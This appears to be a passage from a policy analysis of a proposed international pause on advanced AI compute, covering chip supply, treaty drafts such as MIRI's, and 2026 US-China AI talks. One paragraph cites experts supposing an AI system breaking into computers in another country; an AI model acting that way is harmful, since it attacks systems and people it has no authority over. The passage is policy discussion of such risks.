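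New chips are a much bigger problem. At 2.5-fold annual growth, factories deliver one and a half times the existing stock within a year. If a tenth of those chips went to non-members while everyone else paused, the world would be running 25 percent of its earlier compute instead of 10 percent. A pause that controlled installed chips but not factories could therefore fail within months.

The coverage formulas count only owners and hosts, not suppliers. Taiwan has to cooperate even if it hosts little compute, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. American item-based controls could apply to much of this supply even if neither government signed, but they would be harder to evade if both governments cooperated.

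### Who joins in the published treaty drafts

None of the drafts sets a coverage target, but MIRI's comes closest to naming the necessary members. Under that draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and the agreement would seek worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise the less cautious ones would carry on.

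They estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. This counts against a two-country halt lasting decades, but it suggests that two countries might be nearly enough for Buterin's one to two years, if the estimate still holds and other countries can't buy large numbers of new chips.

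The draft treats members very unequally. Council decisions would need the agreement of both founders, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A Malaysian company would need permission from two foreign governments to train a medium-sized model in Johor, and Malaysia would have no vote on the limits. Only the council's members would pay for the regular budget. In return for accepting these terms, countries that joined could keep using AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while non-members could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions, and possibly other action to disrupt their projects.

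"Coverage" would also mean something different under this agreement, because monitored clusters could keep running existing models. A country could bring all its chips under the agreement without turning most of them off. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden training, which is harder than checking whether a building is drawing power. But host governments might accept monitoring more readily than a shutdown of nearly everything they had built.

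The text is vague about jurisdiction. Each party must prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions". The same phrase appears in *Article I* in If Anyone Builds It, which comes from another version of MIRI's draft. A government could read "jurisdictions" to include its companies' clusters abroad, or only places under its authority. The choice changes the two founders' share by 8.6 points on the baseline assumption, enough to decide whether they reach 90 percent. For an American cluster in a country that refused to join, the limit of 16 H100e would probably resolve the ambiguity in practice, since inspectors could not monitor the site and the owner would have to close it.

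Taiwan gets special treatment because Beijing would not accept it as an ordinary party. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI's researchers propose a similar arrangement for chip factories.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft that also seeks a worldwide moratorium above a set compute threshold. It borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, both of which sought nearly universal membership. The nuclear treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence of coverage. A compute treaty with 190 parties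 that lacked China would cover less compute than one with only the dozen countries that have the most.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the institute's text as one example of an agreement governments could adopt, and its researchers don't claim that any government is close to doing so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in the paper's July conference version that the political will does not yet exist.

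### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI at their Washington summit in September 2026, but neither government has committed to a pause. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides would create a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks in November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the American lead was a year or more and gave it as a reason not to open the technology to China.

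In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggested that the channel could cover an AI system that broke into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

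By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a somewhat broader agenda. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes his speech. These plans resemble the first stage of MIRI's proposal, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds chip limits only later. Bessent's plans do not require either country to declare how many chips it has or where they are.

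The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told the leaders there that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He sounded more flexible afterwards. In the Epoch Times report *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A 90 percent cut in compute would destroy that much value.

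Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would govern how armed forces use AI, and they could comply without shutting down any chips.

China's statements are more favourable to international rules but don't call for less computing. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's wider programme is to spread the technology. He has promoted open-source models, offered to help developing countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation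 Organisation, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A pause would cut off much of the hardware that this programme needs.

The two governments also disagree about who should set the rules. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue in September but wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Washington has accepted only bilateral talks. A United Nations process could bring in the countries that host the missing 8 points, but it would take longer and give many more countries a chance to object. A bilateral agreement could be quicker, but it would reach 90 percent only if Washington used its authority over American companies abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries have just objected to a more limited use of American power abroad, the November rule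 on remote access to chips. For a pause, Beijing would have to accept a much broader use of that power and trust Washington to shut down American companies' clusters in places where Chinese inspectors might not be allowed.

Some American politicians want to go further than the administration. After the summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027. If Congress wrote such a law to bind American companies abroad as well as compute on American territory, it would cover about 81 percent of the world's AI compute, on the 48 percent assumption. Covering the rest would still depend on China and the other host countries.
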